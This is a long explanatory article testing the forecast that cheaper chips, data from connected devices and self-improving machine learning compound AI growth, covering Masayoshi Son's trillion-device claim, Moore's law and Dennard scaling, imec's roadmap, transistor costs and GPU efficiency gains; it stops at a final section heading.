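# How Moore's law, data from connected devices and autonomous machine learning drive the growth of AI

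## The claim that chips, devices and learning machines speed each other up

Most of today's artificial intelligence (AI) is machine learning, which is software that works out its own rules from examples. Older programs followed rules that people wrote. Machine learning needs chips to run on and data to learn from, and both have become far more plentiful over the past few decades. A common forecast is that chips will keep doubling in power, billions of everyday objects will go online and send back data, and machines will learn from that data with less and less human help. In this forecast, each trend speeds up the other two, so AI improves at a compounding rate.

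A transistor is a microscopic electrical switch. A chip is a small piece of silicon that carries transistors, many billions on the largest chips. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Training is the stage in which a computer adjusts a model's internal numbers until the model fits its examples. Inference is running the trained model to get an answer or an action. A connected device is a networked sensor, machine or appliance, such as a smart electricity meter. Together, these devices are called the Internet of Things (IoT), a term that excludes phones, tablets and computers. In the field, "compute" means both computing power and the amount of calculation a job uses.

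### Growth by a constant factor

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor every year. Call the factor g. After t years the quantity stands at g^t times its starting value, so the doubling time T is the solution of g^T = 2. Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

doubling time = ln 2 / ln g

where ln 2 is about 0.693. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research group that tracks the industry, supplies two cases to try it on. The performance that a dollar buys in AI chips has grown 1.49 times a year since 2023. The logarithm of 1.49 is 0.399, and 0.693 divided by 0.399 is 1.7 years. Training compute for the leading language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020. The logarithm of 5 is 1.609, which gives 0.43 years, or 5.2 months.

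Both trends are exponential, but at these rates ten years of growth multiplies the computing power a dollar buys by about 54 and training compute by nearly ten million. Cheaper chips therefore can't account for most of the growth in training compute. They contribute a factor of roughly 1.5 to the fivefold annual increase, and the remaining factor of about 3.4 has to come mainly from spending more money. That fits Epoch AI's estimate that training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 a year.

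An average rate can also hide uneven progress. Price-performance, the computing power that a dollar of chip spending buys, was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell, a new generation of Nvidia chips. Measurements from a single year could have shown almost no improvement or rapid improvement, depending on the year.

### Son's trillion devices

Masayoshi Son, chief executive of the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank, gave a vivid version of the forecast. In September 2016 SoftBank completed its $31 billion purchase of Arm, whose processor designs other companies build into their own chips. VentureBeat reported that those companies had shipped more than 15 billion such chips in 2015. On October 25, 2016, Son opened Arm's developer conference in California. According to *Segars and Son*, a blog account of the event (McLellan, 2016), people kept asking him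 why he wanted Arm, why now and why at a 40% premium. Son answered by pointing to the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal species about 500 million years ago.

In his account, eyes set off the burst. SoftBank's slides for the talk show a body with a sensor, a brain and an actuator (the part that moves), with the claim that sensors developed the brain and so sped up evolution. The next diagram replaces the eyes with connected devices, the brain with AI, and the limbs with cars, drones and robots. The comparison makes a definite claim about AI, that more sensing produces more intelligence. The biology is imprecise, and McLellan noted that nobody seems to know which animal saw first.

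The network-equipment maker Ericsson forecast 15.7 billion connected devices in 2021, and SoftBank extrapolated that forecast to 275 billion in 2035. Son's figure of a trillion is a running total for 2016 to 2035, including devices that owners would have thrown away by then. VentureBeat reported it as a trillion connected devices, more than three times what Son's own chart shows for 2035. Son also expected the monthly data traffic of these devices to rise from 1 exabyte (10^18 bytes) in 2015 to 2.3 zettabytes (2.3 × 10^21 bytes) in 2035. His slide puts the increase at 2,450 times, which means traffic would grow by a factor of 1.48 each year and double every 1.8 years. The Cisco forecast behind the traffic chart ended in 2020, so most of that curve is extrapolation.

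Son pointed out that programs had begun to beat people at recognizing pictures, and predicted that with data from a trillion devices they would become "super AI". After that would come the Singularity, by which he meant machine intelligence greater than the collective intelligence of humanity. The slides put a multiplication sign between "AI" and "IoT" but don't explain how this would happen.

The World Economic Forum's *How the future of computing can make or break the AI revolution* (2019) later supplied some of the missing steps. According to the article, Moore's law had cut the cost of computing by about 30% a year. (At that rate, a dollar bought 1.43 times as much computing each year and twice as much every 1.9 years.) Engineers could therefore put small computers into almost anything. Those computers would collect exabytes of text, speech and images, and models trained on that data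 would become more accurate. This is the standard form of the forecast, and each step can be checked.

Son still predicts superintelligence, but connected devices now play a smaller part in his case for it. In July 2026 he told executives that AI needs almost $5 trillion a year for data centers, chip production, energy and other infrastructure, according to BNN Bloomberg's *SoftBank Group's CEO says US$5 trillion a year needed globally* (2026). The Japan Herald's *SoftBank's CEO outlines 4 pillars to drive AI expansion* (2026) reports that a month earlier he named SoftBank's four priorities as AI models, chips, infrastructure and robotics. That list leaves out the trillion cheap chips in household objects, but it keeps part of the old idea because robots carry sensors.

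### The calmer account: compute, data and algorithms

Thirteen days before Son's talk, the White House released a more sober report, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). It attributed the progress in AI since about 2010 to "three factors that built upon each other". Large collections of data provided raw material for better learning methods, which relied on more powerful computers. The report lists online shopping, businesses, social media, science and government as sources of the data, but not sensors in everyday objects.

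The council and Son cited much the same evidence. The council noted that the best program's error rate in an image-recognition contest fell from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015, compared with about 5% for people. Son's slide showed nearly the same result as accuracy rates, with AI at 96.4% and humans at 94.9%. Son concluded that superintelligence was on its way, but the council thought it very unlikely that machines would match people's general intelligence within 20 years. It recalled that the AI pioneer Herbert Simon had predicted in 1957 that computers would win at chess within ten years, when in fact they took forty.

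Policy writers have since settled on the same three ingredients. *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy* (2020), from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, gave them their usual name, the AI triad, which a guide from the Mercatus Center also uses. CSET illustrates all three with GPT-3, a text generator from OpenAI. The data was human writing. OpenAI's engineers gathered almost a trillion words and filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes. They then trained a model with around 175 billion adjustable numbers to predict the next word, which took days on high-performance computers.

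The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote for governments, gives growth rates for the inputs to AI development. Training compute for the models that use the most of it grows about fivefold a year. Training datasets grow by a factor of 2.5 a year, doubling every nine months. Algorithms become 2 to 6 times more efficient each year, so the compute needed for a given result halves every five to twelve months.

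This account lists what goes into AI but leaves open whether AI, once made, leads to more of those inputs. The popular forecast claims that it does, and also ties each input to one source: compute to Moore's law, data to connected devices, and algorithms to machines that learn without human help. But a company can also get more compute by buying more chips of the same quality, and more data from the web or by having a model generate it. Good evidence for this account is therefore quite weak evidence for the forecast.

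The same caution applies to Son's record. His optimism about how capable machines would become has so far proved more accurate than the council's doubts. By early 2026, leading systems answered PhD-level science questions as well as experts in the subject, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But the training data the report describes is internet text, images and artificially generated material, so Son may have been roughly right about AI's progress but wrong about what would drive it.

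### The chain, link by link

Put as a chain, the forecast makes five causal claims, and each could fail while the others hold.

1. Cheaper chips give more connected devices and more compute. If price-performance stalled and compute went on growing at the old pace, money would be doing the work, and the arithmetic above suggests that it already does most of it. On the device side, the claim would fail if the chip were a trivial part of what a device costs to make, install and maintain. A cheaper chip would then hardly change anyone's decision to buy.

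2. Devices give data. They produce readings, certainly, but a reading helps AI only if it reaches someone who trains a model. The World Economic Forum article itself lists obstacles: privacy law, and the cost of moving and storing so much material. Evidence that devices discard most of what they record, or that it never leaves the building, would count heavily against this link.

3. Data and compute give capability. Diminishing returns would weaken this one. Computation for a single leading training run already costs about $500 million, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and projections for the next generation run from $1 billion to $10 billion. The link could also hold for data in general and still do nothing for the forecast, if models improved just as fast without any data from devices.

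4. Capability gives demand. Better models with flat usage would refute it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has many businesses struggling to adopt AI and consumer trust still low on average. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, takes the opposite view. In NVIDIA (2026), the company's results for the quarter to July 26, he declared that "compute is revenue", meaning that AI now does work that customers pay for. Nvidia's sales had risen 106% in a year. That proves that somebody is paying for chips, which is a little different from proving that the users of AI are.

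5. Demand pays for more chips. What would count against this is a build-out that runs on investors' and lenders' money with no customers' money to follow, because such funding can dry up however good the models are. Nvidia announced in the same results that it was working with financial firms to raise over $500 billion of outside capital for AI infrastructure. Borrowing ahead of revenue is normal for a growing industry, so the announcement settles nothing, but it shows why sales of chips are a poor measure of demand for AI.

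The chain starts with cheaper chips and ends with more chips, so it does not yet form a circle. In *Battle of Exponentials*, Bajikar (2022), a strategist at the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials, explains that growing data increases the number of chips customers buy, while falling transistor costs lower the price of each. Those costs had fallen more slowly in recent years, which he argued helped to explain why chip revenue was growing faster. If he is right, a boom in chip sales can partly result from Moore's law weakening. The circle closes only if the revenue makes the next generation of chips improve faster. Some of it does go into research and development, on which Nvidia's spending rose 64% in the year to July 2026, to $7.1 billion a quarter, but it is much harder to establish whether chips improve any faster as a result.

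Nvidia's accounts also show roughly where the money comes from. Data centers brought in $89.0 billion that quarter, up 117% from a year earlier. Edge computing, the processing of data on or near the device that produced it, brought in $7.2 billion, up 27%. Nvidia includes personal computers in that category, along with cars and robots. The figure understates the device business as a whole, because other firms make the cheap chips that go into sensors. But devices are only a small part of the market for the expensive chips that train and run large models.

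### A weak reading and a strong one

People who repeat the forecast often switch between two claims. The weaker one is that several trends are growing at once. The rates above show that this is true, but the trends needn't be connected for it to be true. Cheaper chips could lower the price of both thermostats and data centers even if no model used data from the thermostats.

On the strong reading, growth in each quantity raises the growth rate of the others. Huang seems to mean something like this when he describes, in NVIDIA's results of November 2025, a "virtuous cycle" in which demand for compute keeps "accelerating and compounding". Compounding alone gives exponential growth at a fixed rate g, which is a straight line on a logarithmic chart. If growth also accelerates, g rises, doubling times get shorter and the line bends upward. Looking for this bend is an imperfect test for feedback,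 since feedback can also hold steady a rate that would otherwise have fallen.

Measurements so far are mixed. Training compute has grown at the same average rate, 5 times a year, since 2020. Epoch AI estimates that growth in the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter slowed from about 6 times a year in 2023 to about 2.5 times a year since 2024. But capability gains did speed up. The best score on Epoch AI's composite index of model performance has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the older type of model. This change came with reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. They reflect an advance in algorithms and in the use of compute at inference, with no obvious link to connected devices. Attributing such a speed-up to a feedback loop requires showing how growth in one quantity led to growth in the next. The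 *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives one possible path, AI systems that contribute to AI research, but that path does not involve sensors either.

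## How transistor doubling works and why it has slowed

In the popular forecast, AI growth starts with cheaper chips, which Moore's law is supposed to explain. Most people know the law as a statement about transistor counts, but it was originally about cost. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, wanted to know how many components a manufacturer should put on one chip to minimize the cost of each component.

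### The cheapest number of components

Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, pointed out that adding a component (a transistor, resistor, diode or capacitor) to a simple circuit costs almost nothing, because it shares the same piece of silicon and the same package. But each added component makes a defect more likely, and a single defect can ruin the whole circuit. Past a certain size, so many circuits fail that the cost of each working component starts to rise.

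A toy model shows where the minimum lies. Suppose a piece of silicon costs C and carries N components, and the share of circuits that work is e^(−N/M), where M is large when defects are rare. Then:

cost per working component = (C / N) × e^(N/M)

This is lowest at N = M, where it equals 2.72 × C / M. If engineers halve the chance that a component is defective, M doubles, so the cheapest circuit has twice as many components and each costs half as much. In Moore's argument, then, the same improvement in manufacturing raises the number of components and lowers the cost of each one.

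In a 1995 talk, *1995 SPIE Speech*, Moore said that cost per component in 1962 was lowest for chips with about ten components. By 1965 that number had reached 50, and he expected it to reach about 1,000 in 1970, at a tenth of the 1965 cost per component, and 65,000 in 1975. He based the forecast on only five data points, for the years 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

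Ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, split the roughly 65,000-fold growth since 1959 into three factors in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975). Larger chips had contributed a factor of about 20 and finer lines a factor of 32, or about 640 together. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what he called cleverness, as engineers learned to waste less of the surface on wiring and gaps between components. He thought cleverness could give at most another factor of four, because the best memory chips of 1975 already had almost no wasted space. Without cleverness, the growth would have been 640-fold over 16 years, which is a doubling every 1.7 years. The old pace of doubling every year therefore could not last, and Moore suggested two years instead.

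The famous two-year figure therefore began as a prediction of a slowdown. It has done very well. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) finds that transistor counts kept to it for more than half a century. (The often-repeated figure of 18 months comes from Moore's colleague David House, who was estimating the growth of chip speed.)

### Dennard scaling and the end of faster clocks

Adding transistors to a chip does not automatically make it faster, and could easily have made it much hotter. Moore raised the problem of heat himself in 1965, and answered that smaller structures could run faster on the same power per unit of area. In 1974, Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM turned that idea into a set of design rules.

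If engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor k and lower its voltage by the same factor, the electric field inside, which is voltage divided by distance, stays the same, so the transistor still works as before. Its capacitance, the charge it must move for each volt, falls to 1/k of its former value. It then takes less charge to switch, and it switches k times faster. The energy of each switch is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared, so it falls to 1/k × 1/k², or 1/k³. With k times as many switches a second, each transistor uses 1/k² of its former power. Since k² times as many transistors fit in the same area, the heat from each square millimeter does not change.

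For a doubling of density, k is about 1.4. Each generation therefore gave designers twice as many transistors, which ran 40% faster and used about a third as much energy per switch, with no extra heat. A processor's clock, the signal that sets the pace of its steps, went from about 5 megahertz in the IBM PC of 1981 to about 2 gigahertz in 2000, doubling every 2.2 years.

The recipe failed because supply voltages stopped falling, levelling off near one volt by the mid-2000s. A transistor turns on at a threshold voltage, which has to fall along with the supply voltage or the transistor becomes slow. But a transistor leaks some current even when it is off, and every cut of 60 to 100 millivolts in the threshold increases this leakage about tenfold. The 60-millivolt minimum depends on temperature, not size, so shrinking the transistor doesn't lower it. The insulating layer under the gate, the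 electrode that switches the transistor, had also become only a few atoms thick, and electrons began to tunnel through it.

| Quantity | Voltage falls by k | Voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of area | k² | k² |
| Switching speed | k | k |
| Energy per switch | 1/k³ | 1/k |
| Power per transistor | 1/k² | 1 |
| Heat per unit of area | 1 | k² |

The right-hand column shows why clock speeds stopped rising. At a fixed voltage, each doubling of density with the usual gain in speed also doubles the heat per square millimeter. Even if designers give up the gain in speed, the heat still rises by 40%. Clock speeds leveled off at around 3.5 gigahertz, and the fastest desktop processors today reach only about 6 gigahertz, in short bursts.

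Manufacturers went on doubling the transistors anyway and spent them on more cores, which are complete processors side by side on one chip. That helps only with work that programmers can divide. If a fraction p of a job has to run in sequence, n cores speed it up by a factor of:

1 / (p + (1 − p) / n)

Under Amdahl's law, if 10% of a job can't be divided among cores, sixteen cores give a speed-up of 6.4, and no number of cores can give more than 10. Larger jobs can make better use of the cores. If the divisible part grows in proportion to the number of cores, sixteen cores do 14.5 times as much work in the same time. Training a neural network is this kind of job because it consists mostly of huge numbers of independent multiplications. AI therefore lost much less than most software did when clock speeds stopped rising.

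### What "2 nm" means

Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing, or node, after a length. The current node is "2 nanometers", or N2, and the next ones, A14, A10 and A7, are named in angstroms (tenths of a nanometer). The "2 nanometers" in N2 doesn't refer to the size of any feature on the chip. Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026), a newsletter guide, calls the names marketing and recommends using two physical lengths instead. Gate pitch is the distance from the center of one transistor's gate to the center of the next. Cell height is the height of a standard cell, a small ready-made block of transistors that designers use to build chips. Their product is an area that tracks density fairly well, though real cells vary in width.

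Imec, a Belgian research center where the big chipmakers develop future processes together, gives a gate pitch of 48 nanometers and a cell height of 132 nanometers for a typical 2 nm process. Real processes differ from this. For example, according to Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*, Intel's 18A has a gate pitch of 50 nanometers and a cell height of 160 nanometers in its densest version. Its footprint is therefore about a quarter larger than that of imec's typical process, although the name "18A" suggests something smaller than 2 nm. The older N3 process of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, has a tighter gate pitch than 18A, at 45 nanometers.

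A new node still increases transistor density, but by much less than its name implies. For a typical mix of logic, memory and analog circuits, TSMC claims that its N3E process fits 1.3 times as many transistors into the same area as its 5 nm process from three years earlier. It claims that N2, which came two years after N3E, fits 1.15 times as many as N3E. At those rates, density would double in about eight and ten years, respectively. Intel claims a 30% increase for 18A over its previous node.

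### New shapes for the transistor

Much of the recent progress comes from changing the transistor's shape. In the flat transistors of the 2000s, the gate sat on top of the channel, the strip of silicon through which current flows. As channels got shorter, the gate could no longer fully block current deeper in the silicon, so some leaked through. Around the 14 nm node, the industry turned the channel into an upright fin with the gate on three sides. The newest design, gate-all-around, replaces the fin with a stack of thin horizontal sheets, each surrounded by the gate on all four sides. This reduces leakage further and lets designers choose wide sheets for speed or narrow ones to save power.

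Samsung sold the first gate-all-around chip in 2022, for cryptocurrency mining, according to More Than Moore's *IBM Announces 0.7nm Process Node, Introduces NanoStack*. TSMC did not adopt gate-all-around transistors until its N2 process. TSMC advertises that N2 is 10% to 15% faster than N3E at the same power, or uses 25% to 30% less power at the same speed.

Chipmakers are also changing how power reaches the transistors. Until recently, all wires ran above the transistors, so power had to pass through 15 or more layers of metal that signals also needed. Intel's 18A process delivers power from the back of the chip, and TSMC plans to do the same with its A16 process. This wastes less power and leaves more room for signals on the front. An imec-hosted pilot line has published a design kit for the A14 generation in which backside contacts save 18% of area and 7% of power compared with N2, according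 to Silicon Semiconductor's *NanoIC extends its PDK portfolio*. The kit is meant for trying out designs, so manufactured chips may not match these figures. Not every product needs backside power, and imec and TSMC both expect frontside delivery to remain in use alongside it.

The next step is to stack transistors. Logic circuits use two kinds, n-type and p-type, which now sit side by side. A complementary field-effect transistor (CFET) puts one on top of the other, and Intel's experiments suggest that this shrinks logic circuits by 30% to 50%. The lower transistor is hard to get working. imec's *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies* (September 2026) reports that a new way of contacting it from behind raised the share of lower transistors that worked from 45% to 85% and increased their current fivefold. This is good progress for a laboratory, but a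 chip with billions of transistors can tolerate almost no failures. TSMC's published test circuit has about 1,000 CFET transistors, according to TrendForce's *imec Roadmap Extends to A3 by 2038* (2026).

IBM is further along with a variant in which the upper and lower transistors are staggered. TechInsights' *IBM's NanoStack Transformational or just another CFET* reports a demonstration chip with 100 billion transistors and twice the density of the 2 nm device IBM showed in 2021. Density in IBM's demonstrations thus doubled only once in five years, even though a laboratory doesn't have to make its chips at a profit.

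Stacking also makes heat a problem again. Moore was not worried about heat in 1965 because a flat chip has a cooling surface close to every transistor. Stacking loses part of that advantage, and Tom's Hardware expects heat per unit of area to rise in step with the number of transistors.

Channels made of two-dimensional materials, crystals only a few atoms thick, are further off. Compounds such as molybdenum disulfide still conduct well at that thickness, while silicon conducts badly. In June 2026 imec, TSMC and ASML, which builds the machines that print chip patterns, presented n-type transistors made with molybdenum disulfide and p-type ones made with tungsten compounds (Silicon Semiconductor, *ASML, TSMC and imec bring industry-ready 2D-material transistors closer*, 2026). *Post-silicon era gets closer* (James, 2026) reports that 94% of the devices worked and that the partners used standard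 production tools. The result is evidence that factories might one day handle these materials, but it doesn't yet show how much density they would add, because the gate pitch of 50 nanometers is no tighter than that of silicon transistors already on sale.

### imec's roadmap to the late 2030s

imec updates its plan for the industry regularly, and chipmakers and toolmakers coordinate around it. The 2026 version gives enough numbers to calculate how fast density should grow. In the table, the first three columns after the node come from the roadmap. The last compares each footprint with that of N2.

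| Node | Expected | Gate pitch (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Density relative to N2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | now | 48 | 132 | 1.0 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 | 115 | 1.2 |
| A10 | 2030–2031 | 42 | 98 | 1.5 |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 | 80 | 1.9 |
| A5 | 2035–2036 | 42 | 64 | 2.4 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 | 50 | 3.2 |

If the process names were real lengths, going from 2 to 0.3 nanometers would make a transistor's footprint 44 times smaller. Imec's roadmap projects that the footprint will shrink by a factor of a little over three in twelve years, which means density would double about every seven years. Doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, would give a factor of 64 over the same period. TSMC's forecast that its A14 process will have about 1.2 times the density of N2 agrees with imec's projection.

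Gate pitch stays at 42 nanometers from A10 to A5, so for about five years nearly all the gain in density has to come from reducing cell height, and increasingly from stacking. The calculation leaves out imec's proposal to bond whole layers of circuits on top of each other, which could improve the outlook by fitting two layers of logic into each square millimeter of chip. Huawei already sells a phone processor based on a similar idea. It reached 238 million transistors per square millimeter, 53.5% more than before, according to *跟韬定律一个方向！芯片上下堆叠，商用要等到2036年* (2026), on the Chinese technology news site 快科技. But the second layer is a separate piece of silicon, which adds to the manufacturing cost.

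The dates on imec's roadmap are less reliable than the dimensions. In 2023, Tom's Hardware's *Imec Reveals Sub-1nm Transistor Roadmap, 3D-Stacked CMOS 2.0 Plans* reported that imec expected CFETs at the A10 node in 2028. By mid-2026 the date had moved to 2033. In November 2026 imec's chief executive, Patrick Vandenameele, expected real commercial use in 2036, 快科技 reports. The last node on the roadmap, A2, was once expected by 2036, according to Bits&Chips, but imec now expects it in 2041. No manufacturer has announced a date for mass production of CFETs.

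Forecasts of when transistors will stop shrinking have also been wrong. In 2015 the industry's own roadmap committee concluded that by 2021 it would no longer be economical to make transistors smaller, and that manufacturers would add layers instead (*Transistors may stop shrinking in five years*, Physics Today, 2016). The committee was right about the direction, but imec now expects the gate pitch to keep shrinking until about 2030.

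### Density, transistors per package, cost and energy

People who argue about Moore's law often have different quantities in mind. This hardly mattered while Dennard scaling lasted, because all of them improved together. Since it ended, they have improved at different rates.

Density, the number of transistors in a given area, is still rising, but the rate depends on what the transistors are for. Processors keep the data they need most often in on-chip memory called SRAM, which uses six transistors per bit. TSMC's densest SRAM cell measured 0.021 square micrometers in both its 5 nm process and the later N3E process, while its logic became 1.6 times as dense. Engineers had already packed SRAM cells so tightly that little room remained to shrink them, and very small transistors vary too much for memory to be reliable. TSMC's newer N2 process fits only about a tenth more memory per square millimeter.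 This is a problem for AI chips, which spend much of their time idle until data arrives. imec proposes moving memory off the expensive silicon, onto separate layers or onto the base that connects the chips. According to Always Be Curious, imec expects memory density on that base to rise from about 40 megabits per square millimeter now to 300 in 2041, doubling about every five years.

The number of transistors per package has grown much faster. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, has 80 billion transistors. Its successor Blackwell, from 2024, has 208 billion, and Rubin, from 2026, has 336 billion. That is a doubling every 1.9 years, almost exactly Moore's rate. But the H100 is one piece of silicon, while Blackwell and Rubin each join two, because the printing machines can't expose a larger area at once. The number per piece of silicon rose from 80 to 168 billion, a doubling every 3.7 years. Nvidia got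 the rest by using twice as much silicon. Moore anticipated this too, writing in 1965 that it might prove cheaper to build large systems out of smaller parts, "which are separately packaged and interconnected".

Progress has slowed most in cost per transistor, the quantity Moore started from. Milind Shah of Google presented an estimate in late 2023 that this cost had been flat since the 28 nm generation, which went into production around 2011. It may even have risen at the newest nodes. TSMC doesn't publish prices, but press reports put a finished N3 wafer, the silicon disc from which a factory cuts chips, at about $20,000 and an N2 wafer at about $30,000. If an N2 wafer costs 1.5 times as much and fits 1.15 times as many transistors in the same area, each transistor costs about 30% more. This figure is rough because it ignores the share of chips that fail and includes TSMC's profit, which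 is high while factory capacity is scarce. Still, the error would have to be large for the cost to have halved, as people expect from Moore's law. imec's former chief executive Luc Van den hove has called rising cost one of the "walls" in the industry's way.

The maker of a cheap sensor gains little by moving its chip to a newer node, because the transistors there aren't cheaper. According to Epoch AI's data, AI chips have kept giving more computation per dollar even in years when transistors barely got cheaper, so most of that gain must have come from using transistors better.

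The energy used per operation is still falling, but more slowly than before. Over some 60 years, the energy a computer needed for a given calculation halved about every year and a half, according to Our World in Data. Jonathan Koomey, who produced much of this data, later found that the halving time had lengthened to about 2.6 years after 2000. TSMC claims 25% to 30% less power for N2 after two years, which corresponds to halving every four to five years from the manufacturing process alone. For data centers that can't get enough electricity, this is probably the most valuable improvement left, and it is why customers pay for N2 even if its transistors cost more.

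### The research behind each doubling

The doublings have also taken more and more work. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured this through research productivity, which they defined as the growth rate of an output divided by the number of people working to improve it. For chips, the output was transistor count, which had grown by a steady 35% a year. They calculated an "effective" number of researchers by dividing the total research spending of chipmakers and their suppliers by the wage of a skilled worker.

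The number of researchers rose about 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while transistor counts kept growing at 35% a year. Each researcher therefore contributed one eighteenth as much to the growth rate in 2014 as in 1971, a decline of almost 7% a year. The industry had to double its research effort about every ten years to keep the doubling time constant.

The measurement is open to dispute because chipmakers' accounts don't separate the research that made transistors smaller from their other work, and counting transistors misses other ways they have improved. But only a very large correction would remove an 18-fold change. The estimate ends before most of the slowdown in density. If density growth has fallen since then while research spending kept rising, research productivity has dropped faster than the study found.

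Moore's law held because companies kept spending more to sustain it, which a straight line on a logarithmic chart doesn't show. They could afford to do so while chip sales grew quickly, and the money now coming from AI may well prevent a sharper slowdown. However, that money would have to grow exponentially just to keep the rate of doubling constant.

### Dead or alive

In 2022 Nvidia's Jensen Huang declared Moore's law dead because wafers had become much more expensive and chip prices were no longer falling. imec's leaders disagree, and eeNews Europe's *imec charts path beyond 1nm* quotes Van den hove as "convinced that Moore's Law will not stop". The imec roadmap that PC Gamer's *New chip industry roadmap* presented as a refutation of Huang is a plan for making transistors denser. It contains no prices, so it does not contradict his argument about cost, and both men can be right.

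Defenders of Moore's law also define it differently. Marc Heyns of imec, in *What Comes Next*, was optimistic about it "purely as an economic law", by which he meant more functions at lower cost. That is close to what Moore wrote in 1965. The evidence for this version is now weakest if cost is measured per transistor, but stronger if it is measured per useful calculation. Intel, which has more reason than most to defend the law, defines it in its *Press Kit* as a doubling every two years "with minimal rise in cost". A 50% increase in the price of a wafer is hard to reconcile with that definition. Intel also aims to put a trillion transistors in one package by 2030, a target that counts transistors per package rather than per chip.

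Moore's law has slowed. The number of transistors on Nvidia's chips now doubles every three to four years, or every seven or more if the chip stays the same size. Progress at that rate is still very valuable, but it no longer makes transistors cheaper, and the forecast depends on their getting cheaper.

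## Where the growth in AI computing power comes from

Transistors have almost stopped getting cheaper, yet the chips that run AI have kept improving quickly. Most AI computing runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), which Nvidia and its rivals first built to draw images for games. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming et al., 2026) compiles the specifications of 102 GPUs that Nvidia released for data centers between 2007 and 2025. Their speed in 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years on average. If only the fastest GPU of each year is counted, speed grew 69% a year, price 23% and power use 9%. These trends imply that speed per dollar rose about 37% a year.

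The measured rate at which AI chips get faster depends heavily on what counts as an operation. Epoch AI finds that they get 36% faster each year at ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues get a higher figure partly because they include the special matrix units that Nvidia added in 2017. Nvidia's count, in which speed doubles every year, also includes the gains from switching to shorter numbers. Most of the difference between these rates comes from changes in chip design.

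### More arithmetic per instruction

Training or running a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices, and adding up the products. An ordinary processor core does this in small steps, and for each one it has to fetch and decode an instruction and fetch the numbers, which can take far more energy than the arithmetic. In the talk *Hardware for Deep Learning*, Nvidia's chief scientist Dally (2023) put this overhead at about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per instruction on a GPU. Having each instruction do more arithmetic reduces the overhead per operation. In the table, a multiply-add is one multiplication followed by one addition, and the last column divides the total energy by the number of multiply-adds.

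| Instruction | Multiply-adds | Arithmetic (pJ) | Overhead (pJ) | Energy per multiply-add (pJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single multiply-add | 1 | 1.5 | 30 | 31.5 |
| Four products, summed | 4 | 6 | 30 | 9.0 |
| Product of two 4×4 matrices | 64 | 110 | 30 | 2.2 |

The matrix instruction reduces the energy per multiply-add by a factor of 14, without any improvement in the transistors. Nvidia calls the units that carry it out tensor cores, and first included them in its V100 chip in 2017. According to Nvidia's data sheet, the V100 does 15.7 trillion operations a second in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and 125 trillion on its tensor cores, eight times as many. Part of this speedup comes from multiplying 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones. On the previous chip, the P100, that switch doubled the speed, so the tensor cores' design probably accounts for the remaining factor of about four.

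This specialization has hurt other users. Scientific simulations often need 64-bit numbers, and Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 64-bit speed peaked with the H100 in 2022 and has fallen since. Nvidia now uses silicon for AI that it previously used for 64-bit arithmetic.

### Shorter numbers and skipped zeros

A 32-bit number has about seven significant decimal digits. Neural networks work well with much less precise numbers because each result is a sum of many products, and small rounding errors tend to cancel out. AI developers have therefore moved from 32 bits to 16, then to 8, and for some work to 4.

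Multiplying shorter numbers takes much less work. In long multiplication, every digit of one number is multiplied by every digit of the other, so the work grows with the square of the length. By Dally's figures, multiplying two 32-bit integers takes 3.1 picojoules and multiplying two 8-bit integers takes 0.2, about a sixteenth as much. But a chip also has to store and move its numbers, and that work falls only in proportion to their length. As a rough rule, halving the precision doubles a chip's speed, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*.

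Four bits can represent only 16 different values. Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, makes up for this by giving each block of 16 numbers its own 8-bit scale factor, so that one block can hold tiny numbers and the next large ones. The scale factor adds half a bit per number, so a model in this format needs 4.5 bits per number instead of 16, which reduces its memory use by a factor of about 3.6. Nvidia reports that accuracy at inference is often within 1% of the accuracy with 8-bit numbers.

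Epoch AI thinks developers had captured most of the easy gains from shorter numbers by 2025, because numbers can't get much shorter than 4 bits. Dally is more optimistic, but his ideas are mostly about using the remaining bits better. For example, a logarithmic format, in which neighboring values differ by a constant ratio, cuts the worst rounding error of a 4-bit number from 13% to 9%. This makes 4-bit numbers more useful but doesn't halve their length again.

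Chips can also skip multiplications by zero. Many of the numbers in a trained model are so close to zero that engineers can set them to zero with little harm. Since 2020, Nvidia's chips have been able to skip the zeros if at least two numbers in every group of four are zero, which doubles the theoretical peak speed. The gain is smaller on the Blackwell Ultra chip, where the 4-bit peak rises from 15,000 trillion to 20,000 trillion operations a second. The speedup requires a model with zeros in the right places, so Del Sozzo and colleagues leave it out of their main trends for the fastest chips.

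### Larger packages, stacked memory and fast links

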